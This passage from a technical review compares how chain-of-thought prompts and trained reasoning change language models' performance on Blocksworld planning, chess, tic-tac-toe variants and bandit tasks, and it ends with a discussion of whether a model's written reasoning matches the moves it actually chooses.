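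The researchers suggest that Qwen2.5 7B made no illegal moves after rolling a six because the decision was simpler. The model had to choose between bringing a new piece into play and moving one already on the board. Since a six allows both, there may have been few illegal answers to give, in which case a perfect score would be weak evidence that the model knew the rules.

The researchers tested every model with direct queries only, so the results do not show whether reasoning would have helped the weaker ones. The tests also found that a model can follow the rules without playing well. When the researchers compared the models' choices with those of a search program that looks two moves ahead, all six agreed with it only 40–46% of the time, including Qwen2.5 7B, despite its many illegal moves. When a piece could either capture or finish, DeepSeek-Chat always captured, while Claude 3.5 Haiku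 usually finished, as the search program did.

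## Chain-of-thought prompts for whole plans

In a game, a player chooses one move and then sees the result, but in most planning tests the model has to write out all its actions in advance. Each action must be legal in the state that the earlier ones produce, and the whole sequence must reach a goal. ACPBench-Hard tested parts of this task separately, such as listing the applicable actions, but a model can do well on the parts and still fail to produce a plan. CoT prompts seldom helped the models of 2023 and 2024 to plan unless the prompt also showed them a method for solving the problem. Models trained to reason now solve far larger problems without such a prompt.

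### A plan in Blocksworld

Most of this research uses Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down, unstack a block from another, or stack one on another. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the hand can do it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it.

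Suppose block C is on A, B is on the table by itself, and the goal is a stack with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear. The hand is empty. | The hand holds C. A is clear. |
| Put down C | The hand holds C. | C is on the table and clear. The hand is empty. |
| Pick up B | B is on the table and clear. The hand is empty. | The hand holds B. |
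| Stack B on C | The hand holds B. C is clear. | B is on C and clear. C is not clear. The hand is empty. |
| Pick up A | A is on the table and clear. The hand is empty. | The hand holds A. |
| Stack A on B | The hand holds A. B is clear. | A is on B and clear. B is not clear. The hand is empty. |

A plan that leaves out "put down C" is illegal, because the hand is still holding C when it tries to pick up B. A plan can also be legal but miss the goal. If the hand puts A on B before moving B, it has to take A off to get B onto C. These failures correspond to illegal moves and bad moves in a game, but the score on a planning test is usually just the share of plans that avoid both.

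### Early results on PlanBench

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) provides a standard set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The prompt contains the rules in plain English, one example problem with its plan, and a new problem to solve. A program then checks every action in the model's plan. GPT-4, released in 2023, solved 34.3% of the problems. It did no better when it only had to describe the state after a series of legal actions, which it did correctly 31.8% of the time.

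That prompt is a direct query, since its example contains only the plan. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, compared the direct query with a CoT prompt on the same problems. The CoT example gave the state before each action, the reason the action was legal and the state after it, and GPT-4 had to write its own plan in the same way. They also tested a version of the problems with misleading names, in which "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". The table gives the number of problems GPT-4 solved.

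| Names in the rules | Direct query (of 600) | CoT prompt (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 206 | 214 |
| Misleading | 26 | 54 |

With ordinary names, the difference of eight problems could easily be due to chance. With misleading names, the number of solved problems doubled. This gain is probably real because it is about three standard errors, although the researchers dismiss it as insignificant. GPT-4 still failed 91% of the time. For comparison, 39 of 50 people (78%) solved a problem picked at random from the set with ordinary names.

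Illegal actions explain only part of the failures. When Valmeekam and colleagues ignored each action's preconditions and the facts it makes false, about 39% of GPT-4's plans still did not reach the goal. About 65% had failed under the real rules, so at least three in five of the failed plans would have failed even if every action had been allowed.

### Prompts from general to specific

The CoT prompt in that experiment showed GPT-4 how to check actions but not how to choose them. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested whether more specific instructions would work better. They wrote five CoT prompts, listed here from the most general to the most specific:

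- **Generic:** The prompt adds "Let's think step by step".
- **State tracking:** The examples give the state before and after each action and explain why the action is legal. The same approach works for any planning problem.
- **General Blocksworld method:** The examples put every block on the table and then build the required stacks. This solves any Blocksworld problem, with a plan at most twice as long as the shortest one.
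- **Stacking:** The examples start with every block on the table and build a single stack.
- **Alphabetical stacking:** The examples do the same, but the stack is always in alphabetical order.

In one experiment, the researchers tested each prompt on the full range of problems it was meant for and found a meaningful improvement only for the narrowest ranges. In another, they gave the models 261 problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is one stack. These need almost no search, because the model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given. The table shows the share of problems solved. The prompts without reasoning are direct queries.

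| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, no reasoning | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| Generic CoT | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| General examples, no reasoning | 13.7% | 16.4% | 6.1% |
| State-tracking CoT | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| General-method CoT | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Stacking examples, no reasoning | 18.0% | 15.7% | under 9% |
| Stacking CoT | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

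Generic chain-of-thought prompting made almost no difference. State tracking did not clearly help either GPT model, and Claude 3 Opus did much worse with it than with the general examples without reasoning. The two prompts that showed a method helped all three models.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that CoT helps only when the examples closely match the problem, and that only the most specific prompt came close to the improvement GPT-4 showed with the stacking prompt. Their figures do not fully support this. Averaged over the three models, the general-method prompt solved 41.8% of the problems and the stacking prompt solved 41.5%. Claude did clearly better with the general method. GPT-4 did better with the stacking prompt, but the difference could be due to chance.

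The two successful prompts both include a procedure for deciding what to do next. GPT-4 solved 6.9% of problems with the state-tracking prompt and 51.3% with the general-method prompt, although both prompts used the same example problems. Similarly, in matrix games, worked examples of a complete method helped far more than a generic instruction to reason.

The other experiment still shows a limit to the general method. On ordinary Blocksworld problems, the model has to take the old stacks apart before it can build the new ones. On the 261 stacking problems, the blocks are already unstacked, which may be why the prompt succeeded there but not on the full range of problems.

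The more a prompt helped, the more work it took to write. The generic instruction takes no effort to write and fits every problem. A program can produce state-tracking examples from the formal rules of any planning problem. Writing the general-method prompt requires knowing how to solve Blocksworld, and the stacking prompts need new examples for each narrow class of problem. Someone who knows a method that well could also write it as a program. Fast Downward, an existing planning program, solved every problem in the study without such advice.

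### Accuracy as problems grow

The examples in the prompts used stacks of two or three blocks, while the test problems had up to 20. Accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew, whichever prompt was used. Stechly and colleagues take this as evidence that the models copied patterns from the examples rather than learning a general procedure.

Accumulated errors could cause a similar decline even in a model that knows the method. A three-block stack takes 4 actions and a 20-block stack takes 38. If a model got each action right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete about 81% of the three-block stacks but about 14% of the 20-block ones.

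To test this explanation, the researchers wrote long arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result is a single digit from 1 to 9. Only 118 basic calculations can occur in such expressions, and all five models they tested got every one right. CoT still failed on long expressions, so the researchers rule out accumulated errors for this task. But to simplify a long expression, a model also has to find the next calculation and copy the rest of the expression correctly. It could make errors in those steps, which the test of 118 separate calculations did not cover.

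CoT worked much better when each step was very simple. In one task, a coin starts heads up, several people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to say which side is up at the end. Without CoT, GPT-4 Turbo was right 56.4% of the time, close to guessing. Generic CoT raised this to 95.7%, and worked examples raised it to 98.9%. With the examples, accuracy stayed at or above 90% until the problems reached 31 steps. The task amounts to checking whether the number of flips is odd or even. In theory, this kind of problem can be too hard for a model to solve in a single pass when the input is long.

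In another task, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a list. On long lists, CoT no longer produced correct answers more often than a direct query did, but its wrong answers were closer to the right one. They tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number.

### Why planning gained less than mathematics

CoT has a much better record outside planning. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons of CoT prompts with direct answers from 110 papers. On average, CoT improved scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. The researchers' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's output contained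 an equals sign.

They also looked at which part of the work CoT improves. For maths problems, a model first wrote a short program that described the calculation. It then gave the answer at once, worked through the program in writing, or passed it to a Python interpreter. Most of the gain over a direct answer came from working through the program rather than from having it, and using the interpreter was better still in most cases. They conclude that CoT mainly helps models carry out symbolic steps and keep track of the results.

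Blocksworld is also a symbolic task, since its rules are formal and a program can solve it. But a school maths problem largely determines which calculations to do, while Blocksworld may allow several legal actions, and the model has to find one that leads to the goal. Tracking the state in writing does not determine which action to take. The general-method prompt removes most of this choice, because the method always specifies whether to take a stack apart or build one. This would explain why state tracking helped GPT-4 so little while the general method helped so much.

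Neither team tested this explanation, and problem length may also matter. Most problems in GSM8K, the set of maths word problems, need two to four steps, while plans for the 600 PlanBench problems have up to 16 actions. Sprague and colleagues use "planning" to mean writing a formal version of a question rather than choosing actions, and their experiments barely covered long plans. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about Blocksworld.

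### The first reasoning models

In September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of o1, the 600 PlanBench problems without examples or a CoT prompt (*Planning in Strawberry Fields*, 2024). It solved 97.8%, while the best model without trained reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. When the problems used misleading names, o1-preview solved 52.8% and Llama under 1%. When random strings replaced the names, o1-preview solved 37.3%.

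o1-preview was much less reliable on longer problems. Valmeekam and colleagues added 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans have 20 to 40 actions, and it solved 23.6% of them. They also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals. It correctly labelled 27 as impossible, wrote a full plan for 54, and returned an empty plan for the other 19 without labelling them impossible.

### Frontier models and classical planners

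Those limits are now out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, updated 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared language models with classical planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions. They wrote 360 new problems, 45 for each of eight kinds of puzzle and delivery task, with up to 477 blocks in the Blocksworld problems. The table gives the number of problems solved. For the second column, they replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

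| Solver | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over them is small and depends on the mix of problems. It solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but it solved only 16 of the problems about planetary rovers, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The planners use far less computing power. Each ran on one processor core for at most 30 minutes per problem and often finished in seconds.

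The prompt ended with "Provide only the plan for the given instance", followed by a checklist, and its two examples showed plans without reasoning. This makes it a direct query for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, but the other language models in the table have trained reasoning. The gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 suggests that trained reasoning makes a large difference, though the two models also differ in other ways. The study had no CoT condition, so it does not show whether a CoT prompt would help these models.

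Gemini's reasoning traces show that it often solved Blocksworld by putting every block on the table and then building the stacks. Stechly's team had to spell out this method in a prompt for the 2024 models.

The traces also show that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised some puzzles despite the random strings. It consistently identified four of the eight kinds, including Blocksworld, and never identified the other four. Memory of familiar puzzles could have helped it with the four it recognised. But it solved seven fewer problems in each group when the names were replaced, so recognition alone does not explain how well it did.

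### Short plans and remaining failures

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could find the shortest one. In their main Blocksworld test, the model had to take one block from each of many towers and build a new tower in a given order. The length of the shortest plan is

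C = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2(k − 1)

Here k is the number of blocks in the new tower, and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of block b at the start. Moving each covering block to the table takes two actions, and so does placing each block of the new tower except the bottom one. With 100 such blocks in towers of the size used, the shortest plan has roughly 750 actions.

Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 blocks to collect, while LAMA began to have difficulty at about 25. When the researchers rewrote the puzzle as an abstract graph with no mention of blocks, Gemini began to fail at around 90 and failed consistently above 150.

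Gemini solved about 58% of the problems in this test and found the shortest plan for only 21%, although the paper describes it as tracking the optimum with near-perfect precision. In a harder version, with two of the required blocks in each tower, it again solved about 58% but found the shortest plan for 10%. Gemini can therefore write very long valid plans, but not reliably, and many are longer than necessary.

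Names still affect some models' performance even on short problems. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced the names of the facts in Blocksworld, such as "clear", without changing the problems themselves. One language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model attempted a plan every time, and the extra failures came from badly formatted and illegal actions. The paper's introduction cites an outdated success rate of under 3% for frontier models on standard planning benchmarks, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 245 out of 360 shows.

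## Models trained to reason, with thinking on and off and in tournaments

Most of the planning results came from comparing different models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which differ in much more than reasoning. Some newer models let researchers turn trained reasoning on or off, and others let them set how much the model reasons, so they can compare a model with itself. In chess, more trained reasoning usually meant stronger play and, for some models, fewer invalid moves. In variants of tic-tac-toe, more trained reasoning made one small model's choices less varied but usually no more accurate.

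### What a thinking switch changes

A CoT prompt often differs from a direct-answer prompt in more than the request for reasoning. For example, it may also contain advice about the game or worked examples. Researchers can use a thinking switch to keep the model and prompt the same and change only whether the model produces a reasoning trace before its reply.

Turning thinking on or off changes more than whether a model reasons before choosing a move. A model writes far more with thinking on, and the same number of tokens could instead produce several direct answers and a vote among them. Few comparisons include that alternative. Developers also train a model for each mode and may put more work into one, so a poor direct answer may reflect the training rather than a limit on what a model can do without thinking first.

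A model may reason in its visible reply even with thinking off, as Claude Opus 4.6 did at its lowest reasoning setting on unfamiliar chess positions. In that case, an experiment that tests the model with thinking on and off is comparing trained reasoning with ordinary written reasoning.

### Tic-tac-toe and three variants

Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. It played ordinary tic-tac-toe and three variants:

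- **Double:** The board has 15 squares and 15 winning lines of three.
- **Cube:** Players mark the 12 corners of two joined cubes. A player wins by holding all four corners of any one of 23 rectangles.
- **Squares:** On a 5x5 board, a player wins by holding four cells that form a small upright square or a tilted one.

Each prompt included the rules, the board, the legal moves and a statement that the model "may reason step-by-step before answering". The text was the same with thinking on and off, so the model was free to write out some reasoning even in the thinking-off mode, which Sha and colleagues call "direct".

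They used 200 positions per game and collected eight answers for each. Some positions called for an immediate win or a block, others for making or preventing a double threat, and the rest for a quieter move. Accuracy is the share of answers that a search program rated optimal. In the squares game the program looked only four moves ahead, so its ratings there are approximate.

To measure variety, the researchers used action entropy:

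H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of answers that choose move a. If X opens in the centre of an ordinary board, O can draw by taking any corner, but loses against perfect play after taking an edge square.

| O's eight answers | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Two in each corner | 100% | 2 bits |
| All in the same corner | 100% | 0 bits |
| All on the same edge square | 0% | 0 bits |

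A player with low entropy is consistent, but it may be consistently wrong.

The study made 24 comparisons, covering four games, three versions of the model and two sets of positions. Entropy was lower with reasoning in 21 of them. In the other three, the model gave nearly the same answer every time, whether reasoning was on or off. Reasoning substantially improved accuracy only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. In the three variants, it had little effect on accuracy or reduced it.

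Only eight of the 24 comparisons isolate the effect of turning thinking on or off. The other 16 use fine-tuned versions, and Sha and colleagues trained separate copies for direct and reasoned answers, so those pairs also differ in their weights. But entropy fell most in the original model, so the main finding does not depend on the fine-tuned ones.

Sha and colleagues suggest that the model starts with a slight preference for one move and that each sentence of evaluation strengthens it. They did not test this. If reasoning had narrowed the choice by finding the best move, accuracy should also have risen, but it did not in three of the four games.

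Low variety in a model's moves does no harm if the model always finds a winning move, but it is a problem if the model is often wrong. Voting among several answers cannot correct a mistake that appears in all of them, and a model that learns by trial and error has to try different moves to find better ones.

The same pattern appeared in full games, where reasoning usually reduced variety more than it raised the model's Elo rating. Each version of the model played 200 games against each of four programs, which ranged from a random player to one that searches for the best move.

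### Fine-tuning and variety

Sha and colleagues fine-tuned the model on four sets of examples. Each set gave either one optimal move per position or all of them, with or without a reasoning trace before the answer. The traces went through every legal move and noted its effect, such as winning at once or blocking a threat.

Training on one optimal move per position made the model more accurate, especially in positions it had trained on, but its entropy fell sharply. With reasoning traces it fell almost to zero. Some loss of variety is unavoidable, since an accurate player has to stop making bad moves. The highest entropy possible at a given accuracy is

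H_max = h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k)

Here n is the number of legal moves, k is the number of optimal ones, and p is the probability of choosing an optimal move. h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability p, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 1. In the example above, O has eight legal moves and four optimal ones, so a perfect player can have an entropy of up to 2 bits. A player that always takes the same corner is equally accurate but has an entropy of 0.

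During training, the model's entropy fell well below this limit, mostly in the first few passes through the data, before accuracy was high. Part of the fall came from the training data. For each position, the one-move examples always used the first optimal move in the search program's list, so they taught the model to play only that move.

Training on all the optimal moves preserved more variety, but the model was often less accurate without reasoning traces. With traces, it was about as accurate on the trained positions as the model trained on one move with reasoning, and its play was more varied. Only this combination consistently had both fairly high accuracy and some variety. The traces also gave the model much more information about each position than a bare move does, so the benefit may not come from the act of reasoning before answering.

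Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, did little to restore the variety lost in fine-tuning. With thinking off, an increase from 0.3 to 0.8 added 0.727 to the original model's entropy over whole games, but only 0.088 to that of the model fine-tuned on one move per position.

Rewriting the prompt also narrowed the model's play. Sha and colleagues used GEPA, a program that tests prompts and revises them after reviewing the model's mistakes. The best prompt raised the original model's Elo rating, but in 200 games against one opponent, the model played only 6 different games, down from 96. Its rating was still well below that of a simple program that wins or blocks when it can and otherwise follows a default rule.

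### Fifteen games outside the training set

Another study tested Qwen3-8B on many more games. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained game programs by having them play themselves, then turned the programs' searches into short written explanations. They trained language models on these explanations and tested the models on 15 other board games. The prompts listed the legal moves.

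The researchers tried two ways of training on the explanations. In imitation, the model learned to reproduce them. In guided training, the model wrote its own answer while a fixed copy of the model, which was given the explanation, indicated which words should come next. As a control, they repeated the guided training with explanations from a simple rule-based player that did no search.

| Training | Legal, thinking off | Wins, thinking off | Legal, thinking on | Wins, thinking on |
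|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 45% | 100% | 53.7% |
| Imitation | 95% | 55% | 30.6% | 16.4% |
| Guided | 85% | 55% | 100% | 62.7% |
| Guided, no search | 90% | 45% | 100% | 55.8% |

Before training, the share of legal answers was 5 percentage points higher with thinking on than with it off, and the win rate was 8.7 points higher. Both differences could be due to chance. Every figure in the thinking-off columns is a multiple of 5%, which would fit a sample of 20 games. If so, the standard error of the 45% win rate is about 11 points.

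The win rates are also inconsistent with another score that Molfetta and colleagues report, which counts a draw as half a win and so should never be lower than the win rate. For the untrained model, this score is lower in both modes, at 42.5% with thinking off and 51.0% with thinking on. The two measures therefore cannot both come from the same games in the way the researchers describe.

The same switch had a much larger effect in mathematics, raising the model's average over six benchmarks from 48.3% to 74.9%, although the scales are not directly comparable. This fits the broader finding that written reasoning helps more with calculation than with most other tasks.

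The results after imitation show why training for each mode matters. The win rate rose with thinking off, but more than two-thirds of the answers became invalid with thinking on, even though the prompt listed the legal moves. The model's mathematics score with thinking on hardly changed, at 75.4%, so the training had not damaged its reasoning in general. The legality figure also counts badly formatted answers as failures, so one possible explanation is that copying short explanations disrupted how the model ends a long trace.

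Guided training gave the best win rate with thinking on, although the model had trained with thinking off. When tested with thinking off, it won more games but gave fewer legal answers.

### Reasoning effort in chess

The evidence from chess is stronger. Kolasani and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of several models in games against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The models could ask for a list of legal moves. The table gives scores out of 100, where 50 means as many wins as losses. The average number of tokens per move is in brackets where known. Each score comes from at least 38 games.

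| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 37.5 (670) | 67.0 (2,338) | – |
| o4-mini | 70.9 (680) | 84.3 (2,156) | 96.1 (5,695) |
| o1 | 78.7 (1,639) | 91.2 (3,309) | – |
| o3 | 96.3 (1,928) | 100.0 (5,040) | – |
| Grok 3 Mini | 58.7 | – | 86.4 |

All five models did better with more reasoning. o4-mini lost no games through invalid replies at any setting, so its whole gain came from better play. o3-mini played better and also lost fewer games by giving too many invalid replies or never settling on a move. These losses fell from 29% of its games at low effort to 2% at medium effort.

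Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, played with thinking on and off. The published percentages correspond to these results:

| Result against the random player | Thinking off (42 games) | Thinking on (37 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 2 | 9 |
| Drawn | 30 | 28 |
| Lost by checkmate | 5 | 0 |
| Lost through invalid replies | 5 | 0 |

With thinking on, the model's score rose from 40.5 to 62.2, a difference of about four standard errors, and it used about 2.6 times as many tokens per move. It stopped losing, but in three-quarters of its games it still failed to beat a random player.

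More effort did not always help against a stronger opponent. On the weakest setting of the chess engine Dragon, o4-mini scored 30.3 at low effort, 53.8 at medium and 61.1 at high. But at high effort, 6 of its 33 games ended because the model took more than ten minutes to reply. Kolasani and colleagues write that they counted such games as losses, but the 61.1 appears to leave them out, since it is based on only 27 games. Counting them as losses would lower the score to 50.0, slightly below the medium-effort score. With a 60-minute limit, four of six games still failed.

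### Comparing different models

Kolasani and colleagues also compared models trained to reason with models that were not. Excluding models that scored zero, the 15 reasoning models beat the random player in 45.4% of their games on average, while the 29 other models did so in 0.7%. Invalid replies ended 24.4% of the reasoning models' games and 71.9% of the other models' games.

These differences do not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning models were often newer and their developers may have trained them on more or better data, including more instruction-following data. Only comparisons within a single model, such as those for o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, support a claim about the effect of reasoning.

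Some reasoning models also did very badly. QwQ-32B wrote an average of 8,158 tokens per move and scored zero, because every game ended in invalid replies or endless requests for information. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 4,585 tokens per move and lost 58% of its games in the same way. It scored 32.3, while GPT-4o, which is not trained to reason, drew most of its games and scored 47.9.

DeepSeek-R1's main problem seems to have been failing to give valid replies. When Kolasani and colleagues had another model read proposals from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 mini and write the final answer, the score rose to 62.9 and no game ended early. GPT-4.1 mini had scored 30.4 alone, so it probably did not contribute most of the improvement.

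### Allowing and forbidding written reasoning

ChessArena directly compares prompts for models without trained reasoning. In its "Blitz" mode, the prompt allows step-by-step reasoning of any length. In "Bullet" mode, the model must give only the move, and the program rejects any reply that contains reasoning. Both prompts include the same general chess advice. Liu and colleagues tested four models in both modes on the same 1,000 positions.

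| Model | Legal without a list, direct | Legal without a list, CoT | Top-three move with a list, direct | Top-three move with a list, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.0% | 71.6% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.2% | 68.4% | 22.5% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 69.1% | 64.2% | 17.8% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.3% | 63.7% | 16.1% | 26.7% |

Without a list of legal moves, three of the four models made legal moves less often when they could reason. GPT-4.1's drop is within the noise, but Claude's is more than three standard errors. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved by about as much. A CoT prompt can therefore make some models break the rules more often in chess, as it did in Goedendag.

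With the list, Qwen3 and DeepSeek chose better moves when they wrote out their reasoning, and Claude probably did too. GPT-4.1 showed no clear change, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that forbidding reasoning severely impairs strategic play is too strong for that model in this test.

Ratings from full games agree more closely with their conclusion. With the list of legal moves, all four models that played in both modes had higher ratings with reasoning:

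| Model | Direct | CoT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1583 | 1686 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1452 | 1654 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1382 | 1553 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1369 | 1483 |

Part of Claude's gap may come from formatting. In direct mode, 25.3% of its attempts were unreadable, compared with 0.3% when it could reason, and repeated failures lose the game. Formatting cannot explain the results for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, which gave no unreadable answers in direct mode.

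Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to play chess, which shows how much results can change with the same prompt. The model first learned from discussions of chess and other models' written analyses. It then practised on single positions, earning rewards for a readable answer, a legal move and, with the most weight, one of Stockfish's top three moves. Without a list, its share of legal moves rose from 9.8% to 66.3% after the first stage and 87.6% after the second. With a list, it chose a top-three move 40.2% of the time, up from 13.4%. The training taught it about chess as well as how to reason, so the gain does not measure reasoning alone.

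### Reconstructing the board

In theory, written reasoning should help most in ChessArena's "Blindfold" mode, where the model gets only the moves played so far. The table shows what share of the models' moves were legal when they had no list of legal moves to choose from. The models could reason in both conditions.

| Model | Trained reasoning | Board given | Only the moves given |
|---|---|---|---|
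| o3 | Yes | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | Yes | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | No | 64.2% | 75.3% |

All four models trained to reason did worse when they had to work out the board, while the other three did slightly or clearly better. Doubao, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all fell below the three models not trained to reason.

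Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao were trying to rebuild the position in writing and had particular trouble after long games. This fits the earlier calculation of how small errors add up when each step depends on the last. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 mostly responded to the opponent's latest move and seemed to be guessing. Such guesses may often be legal because a list of moves looks like the game records in a model's training data. Claude seemed to reconstruct the board using few tokens.

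The theory does not predict accuracy, so the result does not contradict it. o3, a reasoning model, does the task fairly well.

### Tournament standings

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has the newest detailed standings, from a public platform where language models play chess, poker and the party game Werewolf. In chess, each model receives the position and all the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. After an invalid move, the harness reports only that the move was invalid. A model that fails four times in a row loses the game.

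Each pair of models played 40 games, with each model playing each colour in half of them. The researchers set the lowest-rated model's Elo to 0, so the ratings are not comparable with those from other tournaments. The entrants were leading models as of February 2026.

| Model | Elo |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 |
| o3 | 1009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 |
| Grok 4 | 773 |
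| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 |

By the Elo formula, Gemini 3 Pro's 316-point lead over o3 means it should take about 86% of the points in their games. Its lead over Gemini Flash is small enough that it should score only 54% against that model.

A model that runs out of retries loses the game, so the ratings partly measure how well models stick to legal moves, as they do in ChessArena. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also track how often each model has to retry, as a sign of how reliably it gives valid moves.

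Quality of play still mattered a great deal. Stockfish's evaluations show that the models were roughly level in the opening, but in the middle of the game the Gemini models steadily improved their positions while the weaker models' positions got worse. Memorised openings may have helped keep the early positions level. To reduce this effect, the platform also has a version of the tournament that starts from 20 popular openings.

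The standings rank the models' play but don't measure how much reasoning contributed to it, because every model ran with its provider's default settings, which can allow different amounts of thinking, and no model played with thinking on against itself with thinking off. GPT-5.2 finished below o3, an older model from the same company, so a developer's newer models are not always better at chess.

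## When the written reasoning and the chosen move disagree

Most of the experiments so far scored only the final move or plan. A model that reasons first also produces text that people or programs can check and compare with the move. Researchers call this text, or reasoning trace, faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer. A reader can learn from a faithful trace why the model played as it did. In several experiments, however, models worked out the right move and then played another.

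### Three kinds of failure

In the tic-tac-toe position from the first section, X holds squares 1 and 8, O holds 3 and 5, and X wins by playing 7. A model playing X could fail in three ways:

- **Wrong reasoning, followed faithfully:** The model writes that O has no threat and that square 2 is best, then plays 2.
- **Right reasoning, different move:** The model writes that 7 blocks O and creates two threats, then plays 9.
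- **Knowledge that never reaches the text:** The model's internal activity marks 7 as the winning square, but the model writes nothing about it and plays 4.

If the written reasoning clearly points to one move and the model plays another, the reasoning did not determine the move. Even when the two agree, the reasoning may not have caused the move, because the model could have chosen it first and written the reasons afterwards. To find out, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the move changes too.

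| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the reasoning with the move | The model did not act on its reasoning | Whether the reasoning caused the move when the two agree |
| Check the reasoning against the rules | Some statements are false | Whether those statements affected the move |
| Delete or cut off part of the trace | The move depends on that part | Whether the model treats edited text like its own |
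| Train a classifier on the model's internal activity | The activity contains information about the right answer | Whether the model uses that information |

### The knowing-doing gap

The clearest mismatches come from a multi-armed bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among several buttons. Each button pays random rewards around its own unknown average. The player has to balance pressing the best button found so far against trying others that may be better. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule does this by adding a bonus for buttons with few presses. One simple version is

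UCB = average reward so far + √(1 / number of presses)

Suppose red has given an average reward of 0.6 over nine presses, and blue gave a reward of 0.2 on its only press. Red scores 0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93 and blue scores 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so the rule chooses blue. An untried button has an infinite score, so the rule tries every button before repeating any.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) told Gemma2 27B, a Google model from 2024, to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. The model played 64 bandits for 50 turns each. To measure "knowing", the researchers checked whether the button with the highest score in the model's calculation also had the highest true UCB score. To measure "doing", they called the model's choice optimal if that button had the highest true score, and greedy if it was only the best of those tried so far.

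The model usually worked out the right button and then pressed a different one. Its reasoning was correct in 87% of turns, and in those turns it reportedly chose the optimal button 21% of the time and the greedy one 58%. These last two figures may instead be shares of all turns, in which case the model chose the optimal button in about 24% of the turns with correct reasoning.

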